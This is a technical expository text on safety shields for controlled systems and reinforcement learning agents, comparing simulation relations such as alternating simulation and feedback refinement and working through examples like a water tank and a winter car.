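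Such general protection is useful when the requirements change. A robot with n possible safety requirements may face any of 2ⁿ combinations, too many to prepare a shield for each. Corsi and colleagues solve one game per requirement in advance. While the robot is moving, their program keeps only the actions that all the relevant shields allow. In some states, the shields may have no allowed action in common. The program removes these dead ends, along with any states that can no longer avoid them, until none are left. Every step uses the same abstract model, so one proof about its transitions covers every combination. In their experiments, each update took between a fraction of a second and a few seconds, and was up to five times faster than computing a new shield.

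Alternating simulation is sufficient but not necessary, even for carrying over everything a controller can enforce. *Observational Preorders for Alternating Transition Systems* (Demangeon, Dima and Varacca, 2023) gives a counterexample with three possible outcomes, p, q and r. In one game, the environment first decides whether the outcome is p, and if it isn't, the controller chooses between q and r. In the other, the controller first chooses q or r, and the environment then chooses between that outcome and p. In both games, the controller can ensure either "p or q" or "p or r", but nothing stronger.

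Let the first game be the abstract one and the second the concrete one. After the first concrete move, the environment can still choose between p and, say, q. In the abstract game, the first move has already settled whether the outcome is p, so no abstract state matches this concrete state and there is no alternating simulation. Even so, the concrete controller can give every guarantee the abstract controller can.

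A single safety shield needs much less than either kind of general protection. It is enough to find a set I of concrete states such that

- I contains every state in which the shield may start and lies inside K1;
- in every state of I, the shield allows at least one enabled input;
- for every x1 in I and every allowed u1, F1(x1, u1) ⊆ I.

The same induction then works without a relation. The natural candidate for I is R⁻¹(W2), which can pass this test even when R is not an alternating simulation.

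In the winter car's model, F2(fast, brake) = {slow, skidding}. Suppose that a real car braking at high speed can also go straight off the road. Then the obligation on environment moves fails at "fast". But the winning region, {stopped, slow}, still passes the direct test, because the shield never lets the car become fast and so never uses the incorrect row of the model. If the engineer later solves the same game for a different safe set, the new shield may use that row, so the engineer has to repeat the test.

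A direct test can also make the shield less restrictive, because the shield could then allow any enabled u1 for which F1(x1, u1) lies in R⁻¹(W2), even if u1 realizes no abstract input. For example, it might allow gentle braking even though the abstract model includes only full braking.

The proof is difficult because the engineer has to reason about the real successor sets, often for infinitely many states. *An Inductive Synthesis Framework for Verifiable Reinforcement Learning* (2019) does this with formulas instead of a table. Its method finds a simple control program together with an inductive invariant, a set of states that the program provably never leaves, and builds the shield from that set. The paper argues that finite abstractions of complex systems are typically either too coarse to be useful or too large to analyse, and that automatic abstraction tools often need hours even for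 simple four-dimensional systems.

*Scalable Synthesis of Verified Controllers in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021) uses a similar induction over a limited number of steps. Its shield executes a neural network's action only if the next state is certain to be in precomputed sets, and otherwise uses a linear backup controller. If none of those sets contains an unsafe state, the system is safe for the M steps they cover, but the theorem does not guarantee safety beyond that.

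### Progress and needless blocking

A car can satisfy all four obligations without ever leaving its parking space. A strategy for reaching a goal carries over from the abstract game if the controller keeps the necessary memory, but a permissive shield only removes unsafe actions and doesn't make the agent choose a useful one. When the agent proposes an unsafe action, Corsi and colleagues substitute the numerically closest allowed action. They note that this does not ensure good long-term performance and that choosing the best replacement is still an open problem.

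The relation also doesn't prevent the shield from blocking safe actions. The shield in the same paper is as permissive as possible for the abstract game, but not necessarily for the real system. The method may even fail to find a shield when one exists. No sound algorithm can always avoid this, because the general control problem for nonlinear systems is undecidable. A finer grid can reduce unnecessary blocking, but it makes the game larger.

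A claim that a shield interferes as little as possible therefore holds only relative to the model. Alshiekh and colleagues prove such a claim for their shields. For any blocked action, they construct another system that fits both the abstraction and everything observed so far. In that system, taking the action leads to a violation with nonzero probability, whatever the agent does afterwards. A shield built only from the model therefore has to block the action, even though it might be harmless on the real system.

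Hamel-De le Court and colleagues prove that the agent loses almost no reward by using their shield, but the proof assumes that the history of abstract states and actions determines which concrete states the system has passed through. Without this assumption, the best safe policy might behave differently in two concrete states that the shield cannot distinguish, and the shield might be unable to certify that policy. Their soundness theorem does not need this assumption.

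### Why many shield papers never name the relation

When both systems use the same inputs, the engineer can match each abstract input with the real input of the same name. The conditions on moves then become easier to state. For every pair (x1, x2) in R and every input u enabled in x2,

- u is also enabled in x1;
- every x1′ in F1(x1, u) has some x2′ in F2(x2, u) with (x1′, x2′) ∈ R.

The condition on successors is ordinary simulation of the concrete system by the abstract game, with action names preserved. Many papers satisfy the condition on enabled inputs by convention. Cano and colleagues use games in which every action has at least one successor in every state, and Hamel-De le Court and colleagues assume in their main text that every action is enabled everywhere. With that convention, name-preserving simulation is enough, and there is no need to mention alternating simulation.

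Demangeon and colleagues call the version with fixed names "name-aware" alternating simulation. It differs from ordinary simulation with names because the real system may have inputs that the model lacks. The two notions coincide if the matching has to work in both directions. The dry-road model was therefore unsafe, even though it was bisimilar to the real car, because that bisimulation ignored action names.

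A trace is a sequence of observations and actions that a system can produce. *Almost Fair Simulations* (2026) explains that a program satisfies a safety property if all its traces are also traces of a second system that produces only safe behaviour, and that simulation is a simple way to prove this.

Alshiekh and colleagues use traces to define their abstraction. An observer function attaches a label to each concrete state, such as a range of water levels in a tank. A finite automaton reads each label together with the action taken. The automaton is an abstraction if every trace of the real system keeps it within a given set of accepting states. This is a trace-inclusion condition, and the paper does not mention simulation.

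A simulation is nevertheless easy to construct. It relates a concrete state to an automaton state whenever some finite history leads to both. The automaton is deterministic, so each combination of label and action takes it to exactly one next state. Whatever the real system does, the new concrete state and the new automaton state are therefore also related. Trace inclusion ensures that the automaton is still in an accepting state.

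To compute the shield, Alshiekh and colleagues combine this automaton with a second one that tracks the safety requirement. A state of the combined game counts as safe if the requirement still holds or if the first automaton has left its accepting states, so the controller wins whenever behaviour falls outside the model. They justify this by noting that the shield only has to work in environments that fit the abstraction.

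Their correctness proof depends on the same condition. The shield keeps the play in the winning region and can always provide an action, so the system can violate the requirement only after the abstraction automaton has left its accepting states, which means the real system has already done something the model doesn't allow.

This scoring affects what happens after the model turns out to be wrong. The paper's example merges all the states outside the model into a single "paradise" state, from which the controller always wins. Every action there leads back into the winning region, so the shield allows them all. It therefore stops protecting the system as soon as it detects that the model is wrong. An engineer who wants a more cautious response has to add one, such as an emergency stop when the automaton leaves its accepting states.

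The scoring can also wrongly make a state winning if some actions are unavailable. The definition the paper uses for its shields makes every action available in every state. But suppose an engineer applies the method to the winter car, which cannot accelerate in a skid. No real trace contains that combination, so an automaton that rejects it still meets the definition of an abstraction. Accelerating in a skid then counts as a win in the game, so the skidding state becomes winning because of an action the car cannot take. Leaving the word "enabled" out of the winning-region formula causes the same error.

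Some recent papers do state the relation. Corsi and colleagues define a function Q that assigns each concrete state to its cell. For every state x, every input u in the abstract game and every disturbance, the cell of the next state must be one of the abstract successors of Q(x) under u. They identify Q as a feedback refinement relation. Since each state has exactly one cell, Q is also an alternating simulation with shared inputs.

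The same paper's formula for solving the game omits the requirement that an input be enabled. The omission does no harm here because no abstract successor set can be empty. The real system has a next state for every input and disturbance, and the relation requires the model to include that state's cell.

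## Choosing the relation by what the shield can observe

Alternating simulation requires that a suitable real input exist in every concrete state, but not that the shield be able to identify that input from its sensor readings.

In the example of the car heading for an obstacle, suppose that state c, with a car in the next lane and a lorry close behind, can no longer occur. The abstract state A then stands only for a (a car in the next lane) and b (a lorry close behind). The merged model now passes the test, because "avoid" can mean braking in a and steering in b, and the shield certifies both states. But if the car's only sensor points forward, the shield can determine only that the car is in A. Braking would cause a crash in b, and steering would cause one in a. The safety proof is still valid, but it assumes that the shield can read the exact state x1, and this car's shield cannot.

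### Feedback refinement relations

Reissig and colleagues designed feedback refinement relations for controllers that know only the current abstract state. Let U1(x1) and U2(x2) be the sets of inputs enabled in x1 and x2, and let R(x1) be the set of all abstract states related to x1. Applied to a set of concrete states, R gives every abstract state related to at least one of them. R is a feedback refinement relation from S1 to S2 if every concrete state has at least one related abstract state, every abstract input is also a concrete input, and every pair (x1, x2) in R satisfies two conditions:

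> (i) U2(x2) ⊆ U1(x1);
>
> (ii) R(F1(x1,u)) ⊆ F2(x2,u) for every u in U2(x2).

Condition (i) requires the real system to accept every input that the model accepts. If the steering jams in even one of the concrete states that a cell stands for, "steer" must be unavailable in that whole cell of the model.

Condition (ii) is stricter than alternating simulation in two ways. First, both systems must use the same input u, whereas alternating simulation lets the real input vary between the concrete states of a cell. Second, F2(x2,u) must contain every abstract state related to the new concrete state x1′. If x1′ lies in three overlapping cells, a feedback refinement relation requires all three to be in F2(x2,u), while alternating simulation requires only one.

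For the car with the forward sensor, the engineer can no longer use "avoid", because the real car has no such input. The model's inputs have to be "brake" and "steer" instead, which removes A from the winning region, as in the coarse repair of the merged model. This result is correct, because no rule that depends on the cell alone can keep the car safe in both states. To certify both states, the engineer has to fit a rear sensor and split A in two.

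A model with no enabled inputs satisfies both conditions, but its shield allows no inputs. Reissig and colleagues therefore recommend enabling an input in a cell whenever every concrete state in that cell allows it. They also prove that feedback refinement relations compose. If one connects the real system to a detailed model and another connects the detailed model to a coarse one, together they connect the real system to the coarse model. This lets an engineer simplify a system in stages and check each stage separately.

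If the cells partition the state space, R is a function that assigns each concrete state its cell, and translating a safety controller takes a single lookup. *Compositional abstraction and safety synthesis using overlapping symbolic models* (Meyer, Girard and Witrant, 2017) uses this version. *CSymPlan* (2026), a planning method for robot arms with many joints, connects its model to the arm in the same way. Corsi and colleagues chose this relation for their shields because the translation is fast enough to use while a robot is moving.

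### Two problems with alternating simulation

Reissig and colleagues give two small counterexamples to show why they needed a new relation. In both, alternating simulation holds, but a simple controller cannot reproduce the abstract behaviour on the real system.

One counterexample concerns what they call the state information issue. It has three concrete states, renamed here "home", "left" and "right". In left, input 1 leads home and input 0 keeps the system in left. In right, the effects of the two inputs are swapped. The model merges left and right into one abstract state, from which input 0 leads home. The merge still gives an alternating simulation, because the real controller can use 1 in left and 0 in right. But a controller that sees only the merged state must offer the same inputs in both. If it offers 0, the system may stay in left forever, and if it offers 1, the system may stay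 in right forever. The abstract controller gets home in one step, but no translation that uses only the merged state can guarantee the same.

The other counterexample concerns the refinement complexity issue, which is that the translated controller may have to contain the whole abstract model. A concrete system moves back and forth along a corridor with two ends and a middle. In the middle, input 0 leads to the left end and input 1 to the right end. The model has two abstract states for the middle, one entered from the left end and one entered from the right, so an abstract controller without memory can make the system visit the two ends alternately. The real system has only one state for the middle, so a real controller without memory may send the system back to the end it has just left. To copy the abstract behaviour, the real controller has to follow the model's transitions as it runs.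 Reissig and colleagues point out that a model can have millions of states and billions of transitions, which may be too much to store on board.

Requiring every related abstract state to be a successor solves the problem in the corridor example. The model must then allow either version of the middle to follow either end, so the abstract controller can no longer rely on a record that the real system doesn't keep. Sharing inputs does not solve the problem, because both systems already use the same inputs.

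Only the state information issue matters for every safety shield. Visiting both ends of a corridor requires progress, whereas a safety shield can look up its state afresh at each step, as the previous section showed. The car with the forward sensor crashes because it lacks state information, and remembering more about the model would not reveal whether a lorry is behind it.

### Why the relation is sufficient and necessary

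A shield's translation function corresponds to what control theory calls a quantizer, the component that turns a concrete state into an abstract one. Reissig and colleagues prove that if R is a feedback refinement relation, an engineer can connect any abstract controller to the real system through the quantizer alone. The real system then produces only sequences of inputs and cells that the abstract game could have produced.

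The proof follows the system one step at a time:

1. The real system is in x1, and the quantizer reports some related x2. The controller picks an input u enabled in x2.
2. By condition (i), u is also enabled in x1, so the real system can carry it out. The environment picks some x1′ from F1(x1,u).
3. The quantizer reports some x2′ related to x1′. By condition (ii), x2′ is in F2(x2,u), so the abstract game could have made the same move. The argument then starts again from (x1′, x2′).

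The proof makes no assumption about which related cell the quantizer reports. It also holds for controllers with memory, because every sequence of reports the controller receives could also occur in the abstract game. A controller that works in the abstract game therefore works on the real system for any requirement on sequences of states and inputs, including progress, provided the engineer translated the requirement cautiously.

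The converse also holds. If every controller that works with the abstract game can be connected through the quantizer in this way, R must be a feedback refinement relation. Reissig and colleagues prove this by constructing a controller that exposes each possible violation:

- If condition (i) fails, some input u is enabled in x2 but not in a related x1. They take a controller that always picks u. In the abstract game it can continue from x2, but the real system stops in x1.
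- If condition (ii) fails, some real move leads to a state x1′ that is related to an abstract state x2′ outside F2(x2,u). They take a controller that allows every enabled input. The quantizer can report x2 and then x2′, a sequence that is impossible in the abstract game.

An engineer who wants a lookup table to work for every possible requirement therefore cannot use a weaker relation. For a single shield, the direct test on that shield's set of states can still succeed when the relation does not hold.

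Reissig and colleagues show that, under a mild technical condition, any control problem solvable through a feedback refinement relation is also solvable with a model whose abstract states are cells, meaning sets of concrete states. These cells may overlap, and a concrete state is related to every cell that contains it.

### Overlapping cells and noisy sensors

Overlapping cells can cause a controller that observes the exact state to apply the wrong input. *Memoryless concretization relation* gives an example in which the concrete state 2 lies in two cells, b and c. From state 2, input 0 leads to the goal and input 1 leads to an obstacle. The abstract controller's route goes through b, where its input α stands for 0, but in c α stands for 1. A program that translates the controller's choice in every cell containing the current state may therefore apply 1 and hit the obstacle, even though R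 is an alternating simulation.

A safety shield would block α in c, because α leads to the obstacle there. The shield has to search for the winning cell b instead, but it can't do that if the quantizer outputs only c.

A feedback refinement relation makes the search unnecessary. Suppose the quantizer has reported a winning cell x2 and the shield allows u there, so F2(x2,u) lies inside W2. Every cell the quantizer could report next is in R(F1(x1,u)), which is contained in F2(x2,u) and therefore in W2. The shield then has an allowed action whichever cell the quantizer reports.

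The start obligation becomes stricter, however. If the quantizer may report any cell related to a starting state, all of those cells must be winning, whereas a shield that can search needs only one winning cell per starting state.

Sensor noise has the same effect as overlapping cells, even when the engineer starts from a partition. Suppose the cells are one metre long and the position sensor can be off by up to 10 centimetres. A reading between 2 and 3 metres may come from any true position between 1.9 and 3.1 metres. A car at 2.95 metres can appear in either of two cells, so R has to relate its position to both. Reissig and colleagues observe that no method that requires exactly one cell per state can be robust to this kind of error. With the wider relation, the cell from 2 to 3 metres can count as safe only if the whole stretch from 1.9 to 3.1 metres is safe.

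Errors in carrying out an input are easier to include. If the brakes deliver slightly more or less force than the shield requests, the engineer adds all the resulting outcomes to F1.

Sensor errors should not be modeled in the same way, as if the environment moved the system to another state that looks the same. Reissig and colleagues show this with two indistinguishable states, b and c, on the way to a goal. The correct input is 1 in b and 0 in c. If the engineer puts the confusion into the successor map, the controller still receives the true state after each move and always picks the correct input. In reality, the sensor can keep reporting b while the system is in c, so the controller keeps applying 1 and the system never leaves c.

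The same mistake could be fatal in a car whose rear sensor sometimes confuses states a and b. If the confusion is modelled as extra transitions between the two states, braking in a and steering in b would both be certified as safe. Neither state would be certified if the confusion were included in R, because the shield might mistake b for a and brake with a lorry close behind.

### Five relations and their interfaces

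Feedback refinement relations solve both problems by using no information about the exact state within a cell, but many systems have that information. Calbert and colleagues compare five relations, each with different requirements for the interface, their term for the software between the abstract controller and the real system. The interface translates the abstract input u2 into a real input u1 and gives the controller the next abstract state.

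The order of the quantifiers determines what information the interface needs, because a choice can depend only on what comes before it in the formula. In alternating simulation, for example, "there is an x2′" comes after "for every x1′", so the interface can observe the new concrete state before choosing the abstract one. In the following table, ∀ means "for every" and ∃ means "there is".

| Relation | Order of the choices | Information used to pick u1 | Information used to find x2′ |
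|---|---|---|---|
| Alternating simulation | ∀x1 ∀u2 ∃u1 ∀x1′ ∃x2′ | x1, x2, u2 | x2, u2, x1′ |
| Predictive simulation | ∀x1 ∀u2 ∃u1 ∃x2′ ∀x1′ | x1, x2, u2 | x1, x2, u2, u1 |
| Feedforward abstraction | ∀u2 ∃x2′ ∀x1 ∃u1 ∀x1′ | x1, x2, u2, x2′ | x2, u2 |
| Memoryless concretization | ∀x1 ∀u2 ∃u1 ∀x1′ ∀x2′ | x1, x2, u2 | x1′ |
| Feedback refinement | the same, with u1 = u2 | u2 | x1′ |

In the rows for alternating, predictive and feedforward relations, x2′ must be an abstract successor related to x1′. In the other two rows, every abstract state x2′ related to x1′ must be an abstract successor.

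A memoryless concretization relation keeps the requirement on overlapping cells but lets the real input depend on the exact state. For example, the interface can brake harder when the car is at the near end of a cell. The interface doesn't need the model's transitions at runtime, because the cells it may report depend only on the new concrete state.

Unlike the other relations, the predictive and feedforward relations fix the next abstract state before the environment moves. A single cell must then contain every possible real outcome, which is often impossible when the environment has a choice. The winter car fails this condition even if its model is an exact copy in which each state stands for itself. Accelerating from "slow" leads to slow or fast, and no single abstract state stands for both. Braking cannot be used instead, because it leads to "stopped".

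Fixing the next cell in advance can be useful where disturbances are small. Calbert and colleagues demonstrate this with a system that must move through five cells along a line, the same example in which a controller with memory needs at most three steps. One input takes the system straight to the goal from part of a cell, but from the rest of that cell it may leave the system in the same cell. The abstract solution discards this input because of that worst case. A predictive interface takes into account where in the cell the system is, so it can use the shortcut when it works and finish in two steps. This requires storing a finer subdivision of the cell.

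A feedforward interface follows a sequence of cells planned entirely in advance, and always takes three steps in this example. It typically requires a feedback rule that pulls neighbouring states together, so that all states in one cell end up in the same next cell. Neither relation improves a safety shield's guarantee. They are mainly useful when another part of the system has to know the next cell in advance.

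Some of the five relations imply others. Every feedforward relation is predictive, and every predictive relation is an alternating simulation. On the other branch, every feedback refinement relation is a memoryless concretization relation, which is also an alternating simulation. Calbert and colleagues list three conditions under which the differences disappear:

- If each abstract input has exactly one successor, alternating, predictive and feedforward relations coincide.
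- If each concrete state has exactly one cell, alternating simulation and memoryless concretization coincide.
- If the real input always equals the abstract one, memoryless concretization and feedback refinement coincide.

Most published methods use either a model with a single successor per input or a partition into cells. A shield that uses a partition and shares its inputs with the real system meets the last two conditions, so for that shield, alternating simulation with shared inputs is the same as feedback refinement. This is why papers on grid-based shields rarely discuss the distinction.

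Calbert and colleagues also show that the real system combined with a suitable interface is always in a feedback refinement relation with the abstract game. The engineer can therefore use exact state information without giving it to the shield. Suppose the car has an emergency routine that uses its own rear sensor and brakes if there is a car in the next lane or steers if there is a lorry behind. To the shield, "avoid" is then a genuine input that leads to safety from both a and b. The shield needs only the forward sensor, but the safety proof now has to cover the emergency routine and its sensor. The learning agent also has to choose between manoeuvres such as "avoid" instead of controlling the brakes and steering directly.

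### What the stricter relations cost

A stricter relation gives the abstract environment more possible moves. Calbert and colleagues illustrate this in two dimensions with overlapping round cells. The states reachable from one cell under one abstract input lie inside a disc. Alternating simulation requires only enough successor cells to cover the disc, and four are sufficient. Memoryless concretization requires every cell that touches the disc, fifteen in all. The abstract controller must be able to win from every successor cell, so with fifteen it may lose a game it could have won with four.

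An engineer can always turn an alternating simulation into a memoryless concretization relation by adding the missing successors to the model. *Memoryless concretization relation* does this for the example with the obstacle. The cell c becomes a possible successor on the route through b, and that route no longer counts as safe. Only one of the two original solutions remains, a route through a different concrete state. The original model was deterministic, so the engineer could find a route with an ordinary path search, but the modified model requires a strategy that handles several possible outcomes.

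Feedback refinement also requires each input to work for a whole cell, so a controller that picks one input per cell is piecewise constant, meaning its action changes only when the system enters another cell. The same paper shows how this can make a simple problem unsolvable. A point on a line between −L and L has to reach 0, and each input u moves it from x to x + u. The three cells are the negative numbers, 0 and the positive numbers.

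When L = 10 and the input is 4, the point moves from −10 to −6, from −4 to 0, and from −1 to 3. This input can therefore lead from the negative cell to any of the three cells, and the abstract environment can always avoid 0. No other constant input works for the whole cell either, so the abstract game has no solution. With memoryless concretization, the abstract input can stand for the rule u = −x, which takes every point to 0 in one step.

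Smaller cells would not help in this example. A constant input shifts an interval without shrinking it, so it can't move an interval of any positive length onto a single point.

Safety is usually less demanding, because the system only has to stay inside a region. Suppose an unstable system moves from x to 2x + u and has to stay between −1 and 1. With a single cell, no constant input is safe, because doubling stretches the interval to a length of 4. The rule u = −2x is safe because it sends every state to 0, but it depends on the exact state. Two cells are enough for a feedback refinement relation, since the input 1 keeps every negative state in the region and −1 keeps the rest there. If a disturbance can add or subtract 0.1, each cell can be at most 0.9 long, so the relation needs three cells.

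The extra cells become a bigger problem in higher dimensions. Meyer and colleagues note that the number of abstract states typically grows exponentially with the number of dimensions. With three cells per dimension, an abstraction has 9 cells in two dimensions and 59,049 in ten.

Piecewise constant control is less limiting for a permissive shield than for a fixed controller. The shield allows the same inputs throughout a cell, but the agent can choose among them using more information than the shield has. In Hamel-De le Court and colleagues' work on shields that limit the probability of harm, the shield uses only an abstract observation and its own memory, while the agent's policy can depend on the full history of concrete states. An agent driving a car could therefore brake gently at the far end of a cell and harder at the near end, if the shield allows both. But it can't use an input that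 is safe at only one end, because the shield has to block that input throughout the cell.

### Matching the relation to the shield

If the relation is stricter than the sensors require, the shield may block too much, and if it is weaker, the shield may be unable to carry out the strategy that the proof relies on. The following choices are for safety shields. Goals that require progress may also need memory when cells overlap, unless the relation is a memoryless concretization or feedback refinement relation.

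| What the shield knows at each step | What it can send to the system | Relation to prove |
|---|---|---|
| The exact state, and all the cells that contain it | An input chosen for that state | Alternating simulation |
| The exact state, but only one of the cells that contain it | An input chosen for that state | Memoryless concretization |
| All the cells that contain the state, but not the exact state | An input that must work for a whole cell | Alternating simulation with shared inputs |
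| The cell of a partition, without error | An input that must work for the whole cell | Feedback refinement, which here equals alternating simulation with shared inputs |
| One of several possible cells, because cells overlap or sensors are noisy | An input that must work for the whole cell | Feedback refinement, with any sensor error included in R |
| Only a cell, while a low-level routine reads the exact state | The name of a manoeuvre | Feedback refinement for the system combined with the routine |
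| The exact state, when another component needs the next cell in advance | An input chosen for that state | Predictive simulation, or feedforward abstraction if the choice of the next cell cannot depend on the exact state |

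## Building an abstract game that satisfies the condition

The standard way to build an abstract game that satisfies the chosen relation is to relate each concrete state to the cell that contains it. The construction has five steps:

1. Cut the relevant part of the state space into finitely many cells, and put everything beyond this grid into one extra abstract state, "outside".
2. Call a cell safe only if every state in it is safe.
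3. Enable an input in a cell only if the real system can carry it out from every state in the cell.
4. For each enabled input, make C′ a successor of the cell C if at least one state in C can reach C′ under that input. This includes "outside" if any state in C can leave the grid.
5. Count "outside" as unsafe and enable no inputs there.

Let F1(C,u) be the set of concrete states the system can reach from any state in C under u. Step 4 requires F2(C,u) to contain every C′ that overlaps F1(C,u).

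If x is any concrete state in C and u is any input enabled in C, then by step 3 the real system can carry out u in x. The environment then picks some x′ from F1(x,u), and by step 4 the abstract state containing x′ is in F2(C,u). Both obligations on moves therefore hold with the same input, and step 2 meets the obligation on safe labels. The engineer still has to check that every starting state lies in a winning cell. Reissig and colleagues prove that steps 3 and 4 are exactly what a feedback refinement relation requires when abstract states are cells, and their result also covers overlapping cells.

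Step 5 is easy to get wrong in code. A program that stores only the grid cells may silently discard successors beyond the grid's edge. If a car in the last cell can either stay there or drive off the map, the program records only the harmless outcome. Meyer and colleagues prevent this with an explicit "Out" state. Reissig and colleagues cover the rest of the space with unbounded "overflow" cells in which no input is enabled.

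### Fewer moves for the controller, more for the environment

Step 3 under-approximates the controller and step 4 over-approximates the environment, as a sound abstraction must. Engineers can disable braking in a cell if they are unsure whether the brakes work throughout it, and can add a neighbouring cell as a successor if they are unsure whether the car can reach it. These choices cannot make the shield unsafe, though they may make it more restrictive.

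The may- and must-transitions of de Alfaro and colleagues express the same idea. *Scalable Verification of Strategy Logic through Three-valued Abstraction* (Belardinelli, Ferrando and colleagues, 2023) extends it to actions. Its method checks statements about which strategies exist in games with many players. To prove that a player has a winning strategy, the method restricts the player to must-actions and requires the strategy to succeed on every play that the may-transitions permit. To prove that no such strategy exists, it lets the player use all may-actions and shows that each strategy fails on some play made of must-transitions. If neither proof succeeds, the answer is "undefined". A definite answer also holds for the concrete game.

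Their condition on must-actions is stricter than step 3. For every combination of must-actions, each abstract state needs at least one successor that all its concrete states can reach. A shield doesn't need a shared successor. If an input moves half of a cell's states left and half right, the shield can still allow it if both destinations are winning.

Belardinelli and colleagues tested the method on a scheduler that assigns a processor to competing processes, checking that no two processes ever hold the processor at once. With nine processes, merging all the states in which some process is waiting reduced the model from 2,817 states to 12, and from about 5.9 million transitions to 123 may-transitions. Building the small model took 18 minutes and checking it took 29 seconds. Without abstraction, checking three processes took about an hour, and checking four exceeded the three-hour limit.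 The abstraction gave a definite answer for 83% of 10,000 randomly generated statements about the scheduler.

### A water tank by hand

Alshiekh and colleagues use a hot-water tank that holds 100 litres and must never overflow or run dry. The outflow is always between 0 and 1 litre per second. The inflow is between 1 and 2 litres per second while the inlet valve is open, and zero while it is closed. The controller sets the valve once a second, but after each switch it must keep the new setting for at least three seconds to limit wear.

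Let cell k be the set of levels [k, k+1). The level must stay strictly between 0 and 100. Cell 0 contains level 0, so step 2 rules it out, and the safe cells are 1 to 99.

With the valve open, the level changes by between 0 (1 litre in, 1 out) and +2 (2 in, none out). A level in [k, k+1) can therefore end up anywhere in [k, k+3), so the successors are k, k+1 and k+2. With the valve closed, the level changes by between −1 and 0, so it ends up in [k−1, k+1) and the successors are k−1 and k.

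To express the three-second rule, each abstract state also records the valve's setting and r, the number of seconds the valve must still keep that setting. The valve can switch only when r = 0, and one second after a switch, r = 2. With 99 safe cells, two settings and three values of r, the game has 594 safe states.

The iteration for the winning region finishes quickly:

- The first round removes six states in which the next second alone can cause a violation. In four of them, the level is in cell 98 or 99 and the valve must stay open for one or two more seconds. In the other two, the level is in cell 1 and the valve must stay closed for one or two more.
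- The second round removes three states that can lead to one of those six. They are cells 96 and 97 with two seconds of inflow still to come, and cell 2 with two seconds of closure still to come.
- The third round removes nothing, and 585 winning states remain.

If the controller opens the valve in cell k, the highest cells the water can reach after one, two and three seconds are k+2, k+4 and k+6. Since k+6 must be at most 99, the shield lets the controller open the valve only in cell 93 or below. If the controller closes the valve, the lowest cells the water can reach are k−1, k−2 and k−3. Since k−3 must be at least 1, the shield lets the controller close the valve only in cell 4 or above. Neither limit leads to a dead end, because the controller can still close the valve in cell 99 and open it in cell 1.

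Alshiekh and colleagues report the same two numbers. Their shield keeps the valve open until the level reaches 4 and prevents it from being opened above 93. Their game, built from two automata as described earlier, has 602 states, and all but a few are winning. In one state they discuss, the shield has to block "close" even though the level might stay the same for a second and the tank might not run dry.

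The upper limit cannot be improved, since a level just below 94 rises to just below 100 in the worst case. The lower limit is slightly stricter than necessary. Closing is safe from any level above 3 litres, but the shield allows it only from 4 because cell 0 contains both acceptable levels and the empty tank. With half-litre cells, the limit would fall to 3.5.

The game checks the level only once a second, but the level can't peak between two checks because the water never falls while the valve is open and never rises while it is closed. For systems without this property, Reissig and colleagues suggest tightening the requirement at each check so that it also covers the moments in between.

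### The same tank with average flows

Suppose an engineer represents each cell by its midpoint and uses average flows of 1.5 litres per second in and 0.5 out. An open valve then raises the level by 1 litre per second, and a closed one lowers it by 0.5.

From the midpoint k + 0.5, opening the valve leads to k + 1.5, which is in cell k+1. Closing it leads to exactly k, which is still in cell k. In this model, the tank stays in the same cell while the valve is closed and never runs dry. The iteration then allows closing in every safe cell, including cell 1. It allows opening whenever k + 3 is at most 99, so up to cell 96.

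Both limits are unsafe:

- The controller opens the valve at 96 litres, the inflow is 2 litres per second and nobody draws any water. The level reaches 98 after one second and 100 after two, and the valve has to stay open for a third.
- The controller closes the valve at 1.5 litres while the outflow is 1 litre per second. The tank is empty after a second and a half, and the valve can't reopen until three seconds have passed.

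The obligation on environment moves fails in both cases. For example, F2(96, open) contains only cell 97, but the real water can reach cell 98.

The two shortcuts are not equally harmful in this example. With the extreme flows, the midpoint reaches the same cells as the whole cell does, so the shield would have been correct, but only by coincidence. If the level could rise by at most 1.4 litres per second, the midpoint of cell k would reach only cell k+1, although a level near the top of the cell could reach k+2. Estimating successors from sampled runs carries a similar risk, discussed in a later section.

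### Bounding the successors of a nonlinear system

For the tank, two additions give the exact range of outcomes. The range is almost as easy to find for other monotone systems, in which raising any variable now never lowers any variable later. Computing the outcome twice is enough, once with every variable at the low end of its range and once with every variable at the high end. Meyer and colleagues use monotonicity in a model of room temperatures, where a warmer room never makes another room colder.

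Most nonlinear systems are not monotone, and their equations of motion have no simple solution. The engineer then computes a larger set that certainly contains F1(C,u) and makes every cell that overlaps it a successor. Reissig and colleagues do this with a growth bound, a limit on how far apart two neighbouring trajectories can move during one sampling period:

1. Take the centre c of the cell and its half-widths r, one for each dimension.
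2. Compute where the centre ends up after the sampling period τ under input u, ignoring disturbances.
3. Use the growth bound β to calculate new half-widths r′ = β(r,u).
4. Draw a box with these half-widths around the new centre, and make every cell that the box touches a successor.

For a system whose equations are differentiable and whose disturbances are at most w in each dimension, they prove that the following formula is a growth bound:

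> β(r,u) = e^{L(u)τ} r + ∫₀^τ e^{L(u)s} w ds

The first term shows how the cell's initial spread grows or shrinks, and the second adds the accumulated effect of the disturbances. The entry in row i and column j of the matrix L(u) bounds how strongly variable j affects the rate of change of variable i. An off-diagonal entry must be at least the absolute value of the corresponding partial derivative, while a diagonal entry only has to be at least the derivative itself, which may be negative. These bounds must hold wherever the system can go during the sampling period, not only inside the cell. Interval arithmetic, which calculates with ranges instead of single numbers, can find them automatically.

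For example, a trolley's speed v might change at the rate −v + u, with a disturbance of up to 0.1 either way. Here L = −1, and with a sampling period of 0.69 seconds, e^{Lτ} is about one half. The cell from 4 to 5 metres per second has its centre at 4.5 and a half-width of 0.5. If u = 0, the centre falls to 2.25, the half-width shrinks to 0.25 and the disturbance adds 0.05. The new speed is therefore between 1.95 and 2.55. If all cells are 1 metre per second wide, the successors are the cells from 1 to 2 and from 2 to 3, although following only the centre would find just the second.

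Because this system is linear, the box fits exactly. For nonlinear systems, the box is usually too large and may touch cells that the real system can't reach. Reissig and colleagues describe a remedy that takes less computation than a finer grid. They divide a cell into smaller pieces only for this calculation and combine the pieces' successors, so the number of abstract states stays the same. A strict proof also has to allow for numerical errors in computing the centre's path.

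One of their examples is a vehicle that has to patrol between two areas of a maze without hitting the walls. Its state consists of two position coordinates and a heading. The abstract game uses a grid of 51 × 51 × 35 cells, about 91,000, and 49 combinations of speed and steering angle. Headings that differ by a full turn share a cell, so the grid stays finite however often the vehicle turns around. Computing all 37,266,181 transitions took 2.25 seconds, and solving the game took 0.54 seconds. An earlier method took almost four hours for both steps on a similar but simpler problem, though on an older computer.

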